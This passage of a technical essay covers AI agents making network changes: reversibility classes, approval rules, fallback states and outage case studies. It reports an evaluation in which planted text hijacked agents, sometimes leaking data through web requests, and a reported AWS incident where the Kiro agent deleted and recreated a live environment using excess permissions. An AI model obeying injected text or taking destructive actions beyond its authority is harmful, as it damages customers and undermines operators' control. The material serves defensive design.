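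Zhai and colleagues also measure a task by the share of its tools that only read or make exactly reversible changes. If six of the eight tools E1's agent has are of this kind, the ratio is 6/8 = 0.75. They infer that at least a quarter of the agent's actions will then have unavoidable adverse effects if they conflict with new instructions. This holds only if at least a quarter of its actions use the other two tools. For an agent that reads counters a hundred times for every route it announces, the share of such actions would be much smaller.

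The two schemes disagree about information that has left the organisation. Zhai and colleagues treat a sent email as compensable because the sender can send a correction. Waghmare and Sufi class deliberate disclosure to outsiders as R4, even if the sender can delete the message later.

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, calculate a score between 0 and 1 instead of assigning a fixed class. A person first lists the possible undo steps for each tool. Before the agent acts, software searches this list for a sequence that would reverse the plan. An exact undo step scores $w$, the person's confidence in it. If the step works only under a certain condition, it scores $w$ when the condition holds and zero otherwise. A compensating step scores

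$$\phi = w\,(1 - w_{\text{loss}})$$

where $w_{\text{loss}}$ is the share of value lost, for example to a cancellation fee. Actions that irreversibly use something up or affect outsiders score zero. The whole plan gets the score of its weakest step, and POLAR blocks any plan below 0.80.

Suppose an engineer has 0.95 confidence that withdrawing a route compensates for announcing it, and estimates the loss at 0.2. The step scores 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.76, so POLAR blocks the plan even if every other step scores 1. The rule has the opposite weakness with small losses. It is too lenient, because a plan with ten steps that each have a small loss scores no lower than a plan with one such step.

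A more serious problem for networks is that the tested version of POLAR checks the undo against the current state and does not simulate the full state after the change. It could give E1's bad filter a perfect score because deleting a rule exactly reverses adding it, even though the agent could no longer send the deletion once the filter was in place.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Average task scores rose in eight of the 18 combinations of model and business. GPT-OSS-120B's score on the shop tasks fell from 0.455 to 0.213, possibly because POLAR refused legitimate returns and exchanges. In a separate airline test, a version that blocked nearly every change raised the score by 0.087, while the full version raised it by 0.080, so the benefit may have come from refusing actions rather than from searching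 for undo steps. The scores measure task completion and don't show how much harm POLAR prevented.

### Classifying network changes

The ratings below apply Waghmare and Sufi's definitions to six cases and do not come from their own list of tools.

| Change | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Filter edit | R1 if it affects neither customers nor the management link; otherwise usually R3 | The operator has the old filter, but a lost link prevents the agent from restoring it, and blocked customers notice at once |
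| Route announced to other networks | R2 if withdrawing it is enough; R4 if it exposes private traffic | Other networks have already acted on the route, and withdrawal cannot recall packets that went the wrong way |
| DNS record with a one-day cache time | R3 | Outside servers may keep a wrong answer for a day, and only their operators can clear it sooner |
| Deleted key | R3 while the key is recoverable; R4 afterwards | Credential changes are at least R3, and nobody can recreate a lost random key |
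| Firmware upgrade | R3 | The restart interrupts traffic, some devices refuse older versions, and a failed device may need a visit |
| Outage that blocks emergency calls | R4 | Restoring service does not help someone who has already gone without an ambulance |

The route is the most debatable case. Announcing a route deliberately shares information with outsiders, so a strict reader could class every route announcement as R4. That would prevent an agent from doing much of the routine work at the edge of a network, which includes announcing and withdrawing routes.

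The blocked emergency calls are a consequence that any of the other changes could cause, as in the Optus outage described in the next section. The same filter edit may therefore be R1 on a laboratory router and R4 on one that carries emergency calls. A classifier cannot distinguish the two from the command alone. It also needs a prediction of where traffic will go, such as Batfish provides, and a list of the services that depend on each path.

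If every change that could conceivably block an emergency call counted as R4, the agent could change almost nothing. Waghmare and Sufi limit the problem by classifying an action by what it does when it succeeds as requested, leaving malfunctions aside. The effect of E1's filter can't be set aside as a malfunction, because the router did exactly what the agent requested. An operator could reserve R4 for changes that affect emergency calls with no tested alternative path, and use staged rollout and rollback for the remaining risk.

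*SENTINEL-RL*, the system that advises security analysts, is more cautious about what counts as reversible. Its design treats disconnecting a computer or shutting down part of a network as irreversible, even though an engineer can reconnect either, and requires a person to approve these actions. The agent must also supply a rollback script for every action it proposes, but the paper reports no test of whether those scripts work.

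### Slack's DNSSEC outage

On 30 September 2021, engineers at Slack made an outage worse by rolling back a change. No AI agent took part. According to Slack's *The Case of the Recursive Resolvers*, they were introducing DNSSEC, which adds digital signatures to DNS answers. Resolvers, the servers that look up names for users, check these signatures to detect forged answers. A DS record, which the .com name servers publish for Slack, indicates that the answers should be signed.

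Slack's engineers turned on DNSSEC signing for slack.com, watched it for three hours and then published the DS record. Their monitoring showed no problem, but some users could no longer connect. Slack later traced the failures to a bug in Amazon's DNS service. The engineers withdrew the DS record, saw no improvement for nearly an hour, and turned off signing to return to the last healthy configuration.

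Many resolvers then rejected every answer for slack.com. They had stored the DS record, which they could keep for up to 24 hours, so they still expected signatures that Slack no longer sent. The engineers had believed that resolvers never stored DS records from .com. Amazon's web console warns users before they turn signing off, but the team missed the warning because they made the change through Terraform, a tool that applies settings from files.

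Slack had turned signing off twice earlier that month without this problem, because it had not yet published the DS record and resolvers had no copy of it. An agent that judged the rollback by its past success would have rated it safe, even though resolvers outside Slack's control now held the record.

Slack could not simply restore the signatures, because the rollback had deleted two keys. It could recover one, but Amazon would have replaced the other with a new key. Slack later concluded that signing again would not have helped. Its staff asked internet providers to clear their stored records and cleared Google's and Cloudflare's through public web pages. Users of smaller resolvers had to wait. The outage lasted 24 hours and affected less than 1% of Slack's online users.

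A safer rollback would have withdrawn the DS record, waited a day for stored copies to expire, and then turned off signing. The original fault would probably have continued that day, but it would have affected fewer people. The wait would have looked like inaction, which is hard to defend during an outage, and an agent could easily mistake it for a failed rollback.

### Tests of approval by class

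Waghmare and Sufi applied their approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs of agents built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an old model by 2026. The tasks were office work and customer service, not router configuration. In 949 of the runs, an attacker had planted text meant to make the agent do something harmful. The attack succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of these to a particular action.

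| When to ask for approval | Attack actions held for approval | Requests in 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Before severe actions | 9 of 29 | 1,087 |
| Before any write | 18 of 29 | 1,895 |
| By class, with web visits treated as ordinary reads | 18 of 29 | 1,891 |
| By class, with extra checks on web visits | 29 of 29 | 1,904 |

The full rule would have held all 29 attack actions for approval, with nine more requests than the simple read/write rule. The 11 attack actions that the simple rule would have missed all involved web visits, which can leak data because the agent can put stolen text in the address it requests. The full rule therefore treats a web visit as R4 once the agent has read any data, unless the destination is on an approved list. Without this check, grading actions by class did no better than asking for approval before every write. The test is therefore stronger evidence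 for monitoring what leaves the system than for using five classes.

The number of requests could also overload reviewers. Of the 770 harmless runs in which the agent originally completed its task, the full rule would have let it finish only 119 without asking anyone.

The researchers counted the points at which the rule would have triggered a request, but nobody received these requests and the recorded run continued without interruption. A reviewer might have approved some of the attacks. Waghmare and Sufi say that the result is not a general prevention rate and does not show reduced harm in live systems.

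The ratings are uncertain. Waghmare and Sufi's registry rates 536 tools. Sufi reviewed 150 of them and rated 148. His ratings matched the registry's for 75 tools (50.7%), were higher for 67 and were lower for six. His review was not independent, because he is a coauthor and approved AI-suggested ratings in batches for 139 of the tools. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not treat 50.7% as a measure of accuracy.

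The disagreement over R1 is the worrying one for an operator, because the agent may use R1 tools without asking. The registry lists 31 tools as restorable, and the review kept only one of them in that class. Much of the wider disagreement was about who could carry out the recovery and whether outsiders might see the change. An operator can settle some of these questions by making the change on a spare router and trying to undo it with the agent's own login.

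### Ways to handle irreversible actions

Requiring approval is the simplest safeguard, and it should cover any network change rated R3 or R4. The request should name the condition that fails, for example "Outside resolvers may keep this record for 24 hours", and include any warning from the tool. But approval can't correct a mistake that everyone shares. Slack's team discussed its rollback and went ahead because they had all made the same wrong assumption about stored records.

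An agent can make many deletions recoverable. It can disable a filter but keep its text, or disable a key and schedule its deletion for a week later. This doesn't prevent the immediate harm, since disabling a key stops a service just as deleting it does. It is also unsuitable for some private data, which a company may have to erase promptly.

If the agent must overwrite something, software can save a copy of the earlier state first. Under Waghmare and Sufi's rules, this qualifies the action as restorable only after the software confirms that the copy exists. If the copy fails, the action returns to its stricter class. A router's copy should be stored off the device, because the operator may need it when the router no longer starts.

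In Waghmare and Sufi's file tests, restoring the whole file from a saved copy removed another person's later edit in all eight cases. A three-way merge, which compares the original, the agent's version and the current version, kept the later edit when it was in a separate paragraph. When the agent and the other person had edited the same line, the software left the decision to a person. Router settings need more caution, because two changes on different lines may still depend on each other.

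Delaying an irreversible step gives people time to notice a mistake. The agent can leave that step until the rest of the plan has passed its tests, or wait for a fixed period during which anyone can cancel it. A delay does little harm when the agent wants to delete an old key, but it is a poor choice when the agent is adding a filter to block an attack in progress.

An operator can shorten a DNS record's cache time a day before a planned change. Suppose the record is wrong for 10 minutes and resolvers' stored copies expire evenly over time. With a one-day cache time, about 0.7% of resolvers (10 of 1,440 minutes) pick up the wrong answer, and each may keep it for a day. With a five-minute cache time, all of them pick it up, but each has the right answer within five minutes of the correction. The average loss per resolver is 10 minutes in both cases. The short cache time spares a few users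 a day-long outage but exposes everyone to the mistake, so it suits changes that the operator can test quickly. Slack could not shorten the cache time of its DS record, because the .com registry sets it.

Finally, the operator can deny the agent the tool. This suits rare, severe actions, such as erasing a router's storage, because a person can perform them a few times a year with little delay. The permissions on the agent's login have to enforce the ban, because removing a "delete" tool achieves nothing if the agent can still type the same instruction at a command line.

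### The Kiro incident at AWS

The Financial Times and Amazon gave different accounts of what caused an AWS outage in December 2025, and their dispute centred on permissions. An engineer had been using Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, which can act on live cloud systems.

The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* reports that the newspaper relied on four people familiar with the matter. They said engineers let Kiro make certain changes, and that it decided to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours. AWS gave its AI tools the same permissions as the people who ran them, and the engineers did not need the second person's approval that AWS would normally require. Employees also described another outage involving a different tool, Amazon Q Developer.

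Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a tool for tracking customers' spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted the company about it. It called the claim of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false". Kiro asks for authorisation by default, but the engineer had "broader permissions than expected", according to a company statement in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*.

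In March, Fortune (2026) described internal Amazon documents that other news organisations had seen. An early version listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but CNBC reported that Amazon removed the reference before staff were due to discuss it at a meeting. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI and that AI had not caused it.

The newspaper's sources were anonymous, and Amazon sells Kiro, so neither account is easy to verify. They conflict less than they seem to, since both describe an engineer's AI tool with more access than it should have had. Amazon is right that a person or a script with the same role could have caused the same outage. But access controls exist partly to contain an agent's bad decisions, so a fault in them does not show that the decision was sound. Neither account explains why recovery took so long or whether anyone had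 saved the old environment. AWS has since required peer review for access to live systems, which would have helped under either account.

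## Choosing the state to fall back to

Permissions and approvals make a harmful change less likely, but the operator also has to choose in advance what happens to a network that loses its agent, its management link or its overseers. The network can keep its last settings, return to an earlier configuration, let traffic pass unchecked, block it, or hand control to something simpler. Google Cloud in 2019 and the Australian telecoms company Optus in 2023 both had such fallbacks, but millions of people still lost service. Ordinary automation caused both outages, and no AI agent was involved in either.

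### Keeping the last settings

A fail-static network goes on forwarding with the settings it had when it lost control. Most routers do this without any special arrangement.

AWS applies the same idea to whole services and calls it static stability. The Amazon Builders' Library article *Static stability using Availability Zones* distinguishes the control plane, which makes changes, from the data plane, which does the daily work. Each physical server that runs customers' programs holds a local copy of everything it needs to route their packets. If the control plane fails, the server misses updates such as a new machine or a new security rule, but it still routes the traffic it carried before.

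A statically stable service also needs its spare capacity running before anything fails. AWS's *Static stability* argues that the most reliable recovery is the one that requires the fewest changes, and starting new servers during an outage requires many. Amazon's usual arrangement spreads a service over three sites with 50% more capacity than it needs, so each site runs at about two thirds of its tested load. In general, a service on $n$ equal sites that must survive the loss of one can load each site to at most

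$$\frac{n-1}{n}$$

of its capacity. With only E1 and E2, each router can run at half. If both ran at 60%, moving E1's traffic to E2 would need 120% of E2's capacity, and a sixth of the packets would be lost.

Keeping the last settings protects customers when the agent or controller disappears and its last decision was right. It does harm when that decision was wrong, as with the filter on E1, and also when the network changes afterwards. If events that need a new setting arrive independently at a rate $\lambda$, the probability that the frozen settings are out of date after a time $t$ is

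$$1 - e^{-\lambda t}$$

In a small network with one such event every ten days, a frozen state has a 1.7% chance of being out of date after four hours. In a large network with 100 a day, the chance reaches 29% in five minutes. Routers handle many of these events by switching to backup paths automatically, so the real figures should be lower, but a large network still can't stay frozen for as long as a small one.

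### Google Cloud, June 2019

Google Cloud (2019) describes an outage on 2 June 2019 in which a fail-static period ended too soon. Maintenance software stops programs on machines before they are serviced. Two wrong settings and a bug let it stop the programs that controlled Google's network in several physical locations at once.

Google's engineers had designed the network to run without these programs for a while, and it ran normally for a few minutes. Then the BGP routes between the affected locations disappeared, capacity fell sharply, and customers' machines in four cloud regions became unreachable.

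| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 11:45 | Maintenance software stops the control programs |
| 11:47–11:49 | Customers start to lose service |
| 13:01 | Engineers know the cause and halt the maintenance software |
| 14:03 | Rebuilt configuration starts to reach the network |
| 15:19 | Capacity starts to return |
| 16:10 | Full service |

Engineers received an alert within two minutes, but their debugging tools had to compete for bandwidth on the congested network. The control programs had also lost their configuration data when they stopped, so the engineers had to rebuild it before they could restart anything properly.

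A window of a few minutes was too short for a recovery that took almost four and a half hours. Diagnosis alone took 76 minutes, although it would probably have been faster without the network congestion. Google said it would lengthen the window and make the control programs store their configuration, which it expected to cut recovery time by a factor of about ten. To decide how long a network should run on its last settings, an operator has to measure how long a complete restart of the controller takes, including when the controller has lost its data.

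The fallback may also fail to work as designed. On 22 October 2019, another control failure should have left existing machines unaffected, but Google Cloud (2019) reported that about 20% of those in one zone lost all their traffic for two and a half hours.

### Returning to a known good configuration

If the agent's last change caused the fault, keeping the latest settings preserves the fault, so the router should go back to the earlier ones. A router that has lost its management link can't get outside help to identify the cause, but losing the link soon after a change is strong evidence that the change caused it.

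Suppose one change in 100 cuts the link, and the link fails for other reasons about once in 30 days. In the 220 seconds after a commit, the probability of an unrelated failure is 220 ÷ 2,592,000, or about 0.0085%. A link that fails within that period therefore failed because of the change with a probability of

$$\frac{0.01}{0.01 + 0.000085} \approx 99\%$$

Even if only one change in 1,000 cut the link, the figure would be 92%. But if the link fails three days after the last commit, the change is an unlikely cause, and reverting it would remove settings that had been working. A confirmed commit avoids this because it reverts only while its timer is running.

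Restoring an old configuration does harm when the rest of the network has changed since it was saved. The old version leaves out customers who joined later, may reopen a security hole since closed, and may not match the new settings on a neighbouring router. An operator can limit this harm by calling a configuration "known good" only if it has passed an outside test and carried a full day's traffic, and by giving it an expiry date. The router should also go back only one version. If that doesn't restore service, the cause probably lies elsewhere, and each further step back discards more good changes.

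Programs that read configuration files need the same kind of fallback. In November 2025, Cloudflare's programs crashed on a corrupted file when they could have kept running on tested default values.

### Letting traffic pass or blocking it

Operators have to choose whether equipment that inspects traffic fails open or closed. If a device that looks for attacks stops working, traffic can either bypass it (failing open), which keeps customers connected but unprotected, or stop there (failing closed).

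For a public website, a few minutes without protection usually do less harm than an outage. For a database of medical records, an outage usually does less harm, because a leak, unlike an outage, cannot be reversed.

Failing open can also bring down the systems behind the failed device. AWS's *REL11-BP05 Use static stability to prevent bimodal behavior* (2022) warns against letting clients bypass a failed cache (a store of recent answers that reduces the main system's work), because the sudden change in demand is likely to cause further failures. Servers behind an attack filter face the same problem if they only have enough capacity for filtered traffic.

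### OpenFlow's two modes

The OpenFlow protocol lets a central controller install forwarding rules on switches. When a packet matches no rule, the switch sends it to the controller. A switch that loses contact with every controller enters one of two modes.

Packt's *Connection interruption procedures* explains that in fail-secure mode, the switch drops packets and messages meant for the controller but keeps its existing rules. In fail-standalone mode, the switch stops depending on the controller and forwards everything as an ordinary Ethernet switch would.

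The name "fail-secure" is misleading, because the mode starts as fail-static and can turn into fail-closed as rules time out with no controller to renew them. If each rule lasts 300 seconds and the controller installed them evenly over time, half are gone 150 seconds after the controller is lost, and all are gone after 300.

Developers of OpenStack, software for running private clouds, had trouble with both modes in 2016. OpenStack had left its software switch, Open vSwitch, in standalone mode. In *Missing secure fail mode on physical bridges*, Mlnarik reported that when a controller was slow to restart under heavy load, the switch fell back after 15 seconds and disrupted traffic. In *Set secure fail mode for physical bridges*, Mlnarik (2016) changed the setting so that the switch would keep its rules in this situation instead of clearing them.

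Three months later, Karis (2016) reported a complete loss of connectivity after a controller reboot and traced it to that change. This probably happened because secure mode preserves rules only while the switch keeps running. A switch that restarts has no rules and forwards no traffic, so it may also block the messages that would bring it new rules.

Standalone mode avoids this problem but removes any protection that the controller's rules provided. Tintel, a developer who packaged Open vSwitch, added a secure option because letting all traffic pass might be a security hazard.

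The switch also needs time to notice that it has lost contact with the controller. Juniper Networks' *OpenFlow virtual switch connection to controller overview* describes an old software release in which the switch waited 120 seconds without receiving a message from the controller, then tried for another 10 seconds to reconnect. With E1's tolerable time of 300 seconds, that would leave 170 seconds for everything else.

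### Optus, November 2023

On 8 November 2023, Optus's network failed across Australia. According to iTnews' *Optus outage blamed on edge router default settings*, the company told a Senate inquiry that about 90 of its routers had disconnected themselves to avoid an overload of routing information. News reports traced this information to an internet exchange run by Singtel, Optus's parent company, after a software upgrade there. The routers disconnected at their default limits.

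Such a limit makes sense for a single router, because too many routes can exhaust its memory and crash it. Disconnecting before that happens also stops the router from passing the flood on. But the 90 routers all received the flood and disconnected at once, so a safeguard for single routers took down the network. A disconnected router can't detect how many others have also disconnected. The operator therefore has to prevent a mass disconnection beforehand, for example by filtering excessive routes where they enter the network, or by having a router reject the extra routes and keep the rest.

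The Parliament of Australia's *Optus' response to the network outage* records that service was largely back by 4 p.m. Optus reconfigured its gateway routers to keep large routing changes from spreading, and its then chief executive conceded that the network "should have coped".

An Australian phone can call the emergency number over any company's network, but it normally looks for another network only when its own has no signal. A tower that keeps transmitting after it has lost the core network, which connects calls, can therefore hold on to phones whose calls it cannot connect. Richard Bean, who led a review of the Optus outage (Australian Government, *Bean Review nationwide Optus outage*), recommended requiring operators to take such towers out of service so that other networks can carry the calls, and the Australian Government agreed. ACMA, the Australian telecoms regulator, found that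 2,145 people could not reach emergency services during the outage, and that Optus then failed to check on the welfare of 369 people who had tried to call (*Optus pays $12 million penalty for Triple Zero outage*, 2024).

The routers did harm by disconnecting. For emergency calls, however, going off the air is the safest option for a tower that has been cut off from the network, because it can do harm if it stays on.

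Since 1 November 2025, a base station that loses the core network has been legally required to "wilt", or stop serving phones so that another network can carry their emergency calls, according to ACMA's *Stronger consumer protections during telco outages* (2025). The requirement applies only when the loss affects emergency calls, because switching off a tower that can still connect them would make matters worse.

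A fallback rule triggered by losing the core may not help when the connection survives but a wrong setting blocks calls. Manekar and Lahiri (2025) reported on a later Optus outage in which hundreds of people could not reach emergency services and two died, in *Inquiry into deadly Optus emergency call outage found failures in firewall upgrade*.

### Handing over to a simpler controller

Mobile networks built to the O-RAN specifications have a fallback controller in every base station. ETSI's *E2 interface* (2024), whose name is unrelated to router E2, requires the station to work independently if the near-real-time controller or the link to it fails. Customers keep their service, though ETSI's *O-RAN Architecture Description* (2026) says the station may lose some of the controller's optimisation.

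O-RAN also covers the case where the controller stops responding during a decision. A base station can pause a procedure, such as moving a phone to another cell, and request a decision from the controller. The controller sets a time limit in advance and specifies whether the station should continue or halt if no answer arrives. Continuing suits a phone that is about to lose its signal, while halting would suit an optional step that uses scarce capacity. If the answer arrives after the time limit, the station rejects it and reports that the timer expired. Treating an unanswered approval request as refused is the same kind of default.

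Lui Sha described the general form of this idea in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001). In his Simplex architecture, a complex controller runs the system, and a monitor switches to a simple, verified controller while the simple one can still take over safely. One of his examples was the Boeing 777, whose secondary flight controller used control laws from the older 747. The design is attractive for language models because engineers never have to verify the complex controller.

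The monitor has to switch early enough. Let $R$ be the set of states from which the simple controller can keep the system safe, $\Delta$ the time between checks, and $\delta$ the time the switch takes. From the present state $x$, the complex controller may continue only if

$$\text{Reach}(x,\, \Delta + \delta) \subseteq R$$

where Reach is every state the system could get into within that time, whatever the complex controller does. If $m$ is the distance from the edge of $R$ and the system can approach that edge at a speed of at most $v$, it is enough that

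$$m > v\,(\Delta + \delta)$$

Suppose an agent decides how much traffic from other regions to admit through routers E1 and E2. Each router can carry 100 gigabits a second, so E2 can replace E1 only while their total traffic is no more than 100 gigabits a second. If that total can grow by 2 gigabits a second each minute, the monitor checks every 5 minutes, and switching takes 2 minutes, the margin must be 2 × (5 + 2) = 14 gigabits a second. The simple controller should therefore take over at 86 gigabits a second and admit no more traffic.

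The filter on E1 made a healthy router unreachable in a single commit, so a monitor that only checked E1 at intervals would have caught the problem too late, however short the interval. For such changes, the monitor has to check, before each command takes effect, whether the simple controller could still restore service afterwards. It could allow a filter edit if E1 had a rollback timer running, or if E2 had room for the traffic and the command to move that traffic did not have to pass through E1.

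Several mechanisms could serve as the simple controller. The most basic is a set of fixed routes. In March 2019, Google's automatic route-learning system failed in one region for more than eight hours, and Google Cloud (2019) reported that traffic on preset static routes continued without disruption. But fixed routes can't redirect traffic around a cable that breaks later. An ordinary routing protocol with fixed settings can, though engineers can verify only some of its behaviour, such as where traffic ends up after any single link fails. Another candidate, the pre-approved move from E1 to E2, is small enough to test completely.

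Whichever fallback the operator chooses, the agent must not be able to edit the fallback's settings, and the monitor must be ordinary software with simple rules. The simple controller will usually use the network less efficiently, so engineers may be tempted to set the switching threshold too close to the limit of safe operation.

### The agent's own safe state

Besides choosing a state for the network, designers need to decide what should happen to the agent's unfinished work, based on how far the agent had got.

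| Stage | Action |
|---|---|
| Drafting | Discard the draft and release the lock |
| Committed but unconfirmed | Cancel the change if the link works; otherwise let the timer expire |
| Midway through a plan | Finish or undo steps until the network is in a state that software has checked |
| Idle | Commit nothing; keep reading if the monitoring still works |

The gateway between the agent and the routers should carry out these actions, because a crashed agent can't. As an exception to the second row, the gateway can confirm the change as usual if the outside test has already passed and only the agent has failed. When oversight has failed, the gateway should let the change revert unless a person approved it beforehand.

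Stopping at once is safe in every stage except the third. Suppose a plan moves ten equal groups of customers from E1 to E2. For each group, the agent first withdraws the route through E1 and then announces one through E2. If it stops between these two steps, a tenth of the customers have no service. If an engineer needs 20 minutes to take over, the loss is 0.1 × 20 = 2 full-network minutes. The gateway could instead announce the missing route in 10 seconds and wait 60 seconds for convergence, which would reduce the loss to about 0.12 full-network minutes. The other nine groups can stay where they are because each has a working route.

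The gateway should go forward or back, whichever reaches a checked state with less harm on the way. It needs permission only for steps already in the plan, and it should not use a language model to generate new ones. If both directions fail, it should make the prepared move to E2 or call an engineer.

The agent should lose its credentials only after that, much as a controlled stop in a factory cuts the power after the machine has come to rest. If an attacker may have taken over the agent, however, the operator should revoke its access immediately and leave the remaining steps to the gateway. Revoking a password or key may not close sessions that are already open, so the gateway should hold the router sessions itself and cut off the agent at the gateway. This also avoids accidentally ending a router session and triggering a revert halfway through the plan.

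Someone then has to find out what happened, so the gateway should record the plan, the steps completed, any running timers and their tokens, and the readings that led to the last decision, with the time of each. It must write this record during the work and store it somewhere other than the agent's host. Google's engineers had to rebuild their configuration data because it was lost along with the programs that used it.

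### Taking control back

Before the agent resumes, the gateway should discard old drafts and queued commands, check that no rollback timer is still running, and issue a new lease with a higher token number. The agent should then read the network's state again rather than continue from where it stopped. If the agent's own change caused the loss, an engineer should find out why before the agent may commit again, and the agent can spend a trial period only proposing changes. Google took this approach after its June outage, saying it would keep the maintenance software off until it had safeguards against a repeat.

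Returning too quickly can be worse than staying in the fallback. Suppose the agent's link fails for 30 seconds every two minutes, and traffic moves to E2 at each failure and back at each recovery. Traffic would then move 60 times an hour. If the routers take 60 seconds to converge after each move, they would be settled for only 30 seconds of every two minutes.

Two measures prevent this. The first is to set a stricter condition for returning than for leaving. Traffic might move to E2 when 5% of test packets go missing, and return only after the loss has stayed below 1% for 10 minutes. The second is to lengthen the wait after each failure, to 20 minutes and then 40, and to leave the decision to a person after the third failure. A related rule in ETSI's O-RAN architecture requires a slow control loop to take significantly longer than the fast loops beneath it, to keep the whole system stable.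 An agent should therefore wait several times as long as the fallback needs to react and settle.

A person may be slow to release the fallback, which prolongs the disruption for customers. In the June 2019 outage, the system that controls Google's VPN gateways, which carry encrypted customer connections, entered a fail-safe state meant to protect the gateways from incorrect changes. Engineers had to take it out of that state by hand in three regions, and the gateways recovered at 16:30, 20 minutes after the rest of the network. An operator can shorten this delay by writing down in advance who may release each fallback and which readings they need to see.

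### A decision table for E1

In the table, we assume that E1 carries three kinds of traffic: ordinary customer traffic, connections to a private database behind one of E1's filters, and emergency calls. We also assume that E2 has enough capacity to carry all of it.

| Loss | Ordinary traffic | Private database | Emergency calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent stops, no work pending | Keep E1's settings | Keep E1's settings | Keep E1's settings |
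| Agent stops midway through a plan | Gateway finishes or undoes the step | The same, but never with the filter removed | Move to E2 if the test calls fail |
| Link lost soon after a commit | Let E1 revert; move to E2 if that fails | Block until a tested filter is in place | Move to E2 at once if the test calls fail |
| Link lost, no recent commit | Keep E1's settings; move to E2 if test traffic fails | Keep the filter | Keep E1's settings; move to E2 if the test calls fail |
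| Oversight lost | Refuse new commits; let unconfirmed ones revert | The same | The same, but allow the prepared move to E2 |
| E1's filter stops working | Let traffic pass | Block | Let calls pass |
| E1 and E2 both lost | Withdraw their routes | Block | Withdraw their routes so that another network can take the calls |

Emergency calls leave E1 sooner than other traffic because the prepared move to E2 restores them after 100 seconds, while E1's rollback takes 280. They should stay on E2 until E1 has rolled back and passed its waiting period.

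The columns conflict if a single filter covers all three kinds of traffic, because one failed filter can't both let emergency calls through and block the database. The operator can give each service its own filter or protect the database with a second filter behind E1. Otherwise, the operator has to choose one column for the whole router by deciding beforehand whether a leaked database or a failed emergency call would be worse.

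## Keeping the fallback independent and tested

The fallbacks in E1's decision table help only if engineers or software can use them during an outage. The gateway has to reach a router, someone has to be able to log in, and the prepared commands have to be available. If any of these depends on the network that has failed, the fallback fails too.

### Common-cause failure

A common-cause failure is the failure of several parts at about the same time for one shared reason. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, note that engineers have studied such failures for almost five decades without agreeing on an exact definition. IEC 61508 accounts for them with a beta factor, $\beta$, the share of a part's failures that also affect its backup. If each of two parts fails with probability $p$ when needed, then roughly

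$$P(\text{both fail}) \approx \beta p + \bigl((1-\beta)\,p\bigr)^2$$

Suppose E1 has two management links, and each is unavailable one time in 100. If their failures were independent, both would be unavailable one time in 10,000. With a beta factor of 0.1, the probability that both are unavailable is 0.1 × 0.01 + 0.009² ≈ 0.0011, or about one time in 900.

According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, IEC 61508 gives beta factors of 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics and 0.01 to 0.1 for field equipment. These figures are for industrial equipment, and two network links can share much more, such as a cable duct, a power supply or a login server. If the second link runs over the network it is meant to repair, the beta factor is close to 1 and the link adds almost no protection.

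### Facebook, October 2021

On 4 October 2021, Facebook's services disappeared from the internet for about six hours. Facebook (2021) traced the outage to routine maintenance on its backbone, the network that connects its data centres. A command meant to assess the backbone's capacity disconnected the entire backbone. An audit tool should have stopped the command, but a bug in the tool let it through. According to Communications of the ACM, the company declined to give more detail, so the exact command and bug remain unknown.

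The loss of the backbone then triggered a fallback. Facebook's name servers stop announcing their BGP routes when they cannot reach the data centres. This makes sense if one site has a broken connection, because users then reach a healthy site. With the whole backbone down, the safeguard acted everywhere at once, as at Optus, and every site withdrew its routes. The name servers were still running, but nobody could reach them.

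Engineers could not connect to the data centres in the usual way, and many of their repair tools needed the unreachable name servers. The out-of-band network, a separate path meant for such emergencies, was also down, and Facebook did not explain why. The next day, Mauch (2021) remarked in *Disaster Recovery Process*, a message to other network engineers, that most out-of-band networks themselves run over the internet.

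Facebook had to send people to the data centres, where strict physical security and routers built to resist tampering slowed them down. The company considers this delay an acceptable tradeoff for better everyday security. That seems reasonable, but an operator can shorten the delay without weakening security by practising the entry procedure.

### Rogers, July 2022

On 8 July 2022, the Canadian telecoms company Rogers lost its mobile and fixed networks, cutting off more than 12 million customers. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), a review for the Canadian regulator, describes the outage, based mainly on information from Rogers.

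Rogers was in the sixth of seven phases of upgrading its core, the central routers that carried both mobile and fixed traffic. At 4:43 a.m., staff deleted a filter that limited which routes other routers passed to the core. By 4:58, the core routers had received more routes than their memory could hold. Unlike Optus's routers, they had no limit on incoming routes, so they crashed.

Rogers first rated the upgrade as high risk. By the sixth phase, its risk algorithm had reduced the rating to low because of earlier successes, so staff did not have to test the change in a laboratory or get higher approval. An operator who gives an agent more authority after a run of successes can make the same mistake if the next change is of a different kind.

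The management network depended on the failed core, and the operations centre had no connection from another provider. Staff also relied on Rogers' own phone service. They took just over two hours to reach the operations centre, and the company took almost five to send other companies' SIM cards to remote sites. Staff initially looked for the fault in the wrong routers because they could not yet read the failed routers' error logs and Rogers had made several changes that night. Finding the cause took about 14 hours, and service was not fully back until the next morning.

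Rogers had not set up automatic rollback on these routers. Xona Partners find it unclear whether rollback would have helped with the filter change, possibly because an engineer could have confirmed the change before losing access. Restoring the filter also would not necessarily have restarted the crashed core.

Both outages began with ordinary network operations, and neither involved an AI agent. But an agent could cause the same kind of outage, and it would lose its own access along with everyone else's.

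### A second way in

A separate management network gives each important router a connection that carries only configuration and monitoring traffic. *Performing Out-of-Band Network Management* (2020), from the US National Security Agency, describes two designs. The physical design has its own ports, cables, switches and servers, so it is more secure but expensive to build and maintain. The virtual design uses the same cables as customer traffic and separates the two with software. It is cheaper, but it stops working when a shared cable or router fails, so it is a poor fallback.

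Rogers now has a physically separate management network. The $261 million it announced after the outage was for splitting the mobile and fixed cores, not the management network, whose cost the review does not give. In its *Secretary General Letter addressed to Jason Ball* (2024), the CRTC said that Rogers' measures had addressed the cause of the outage.

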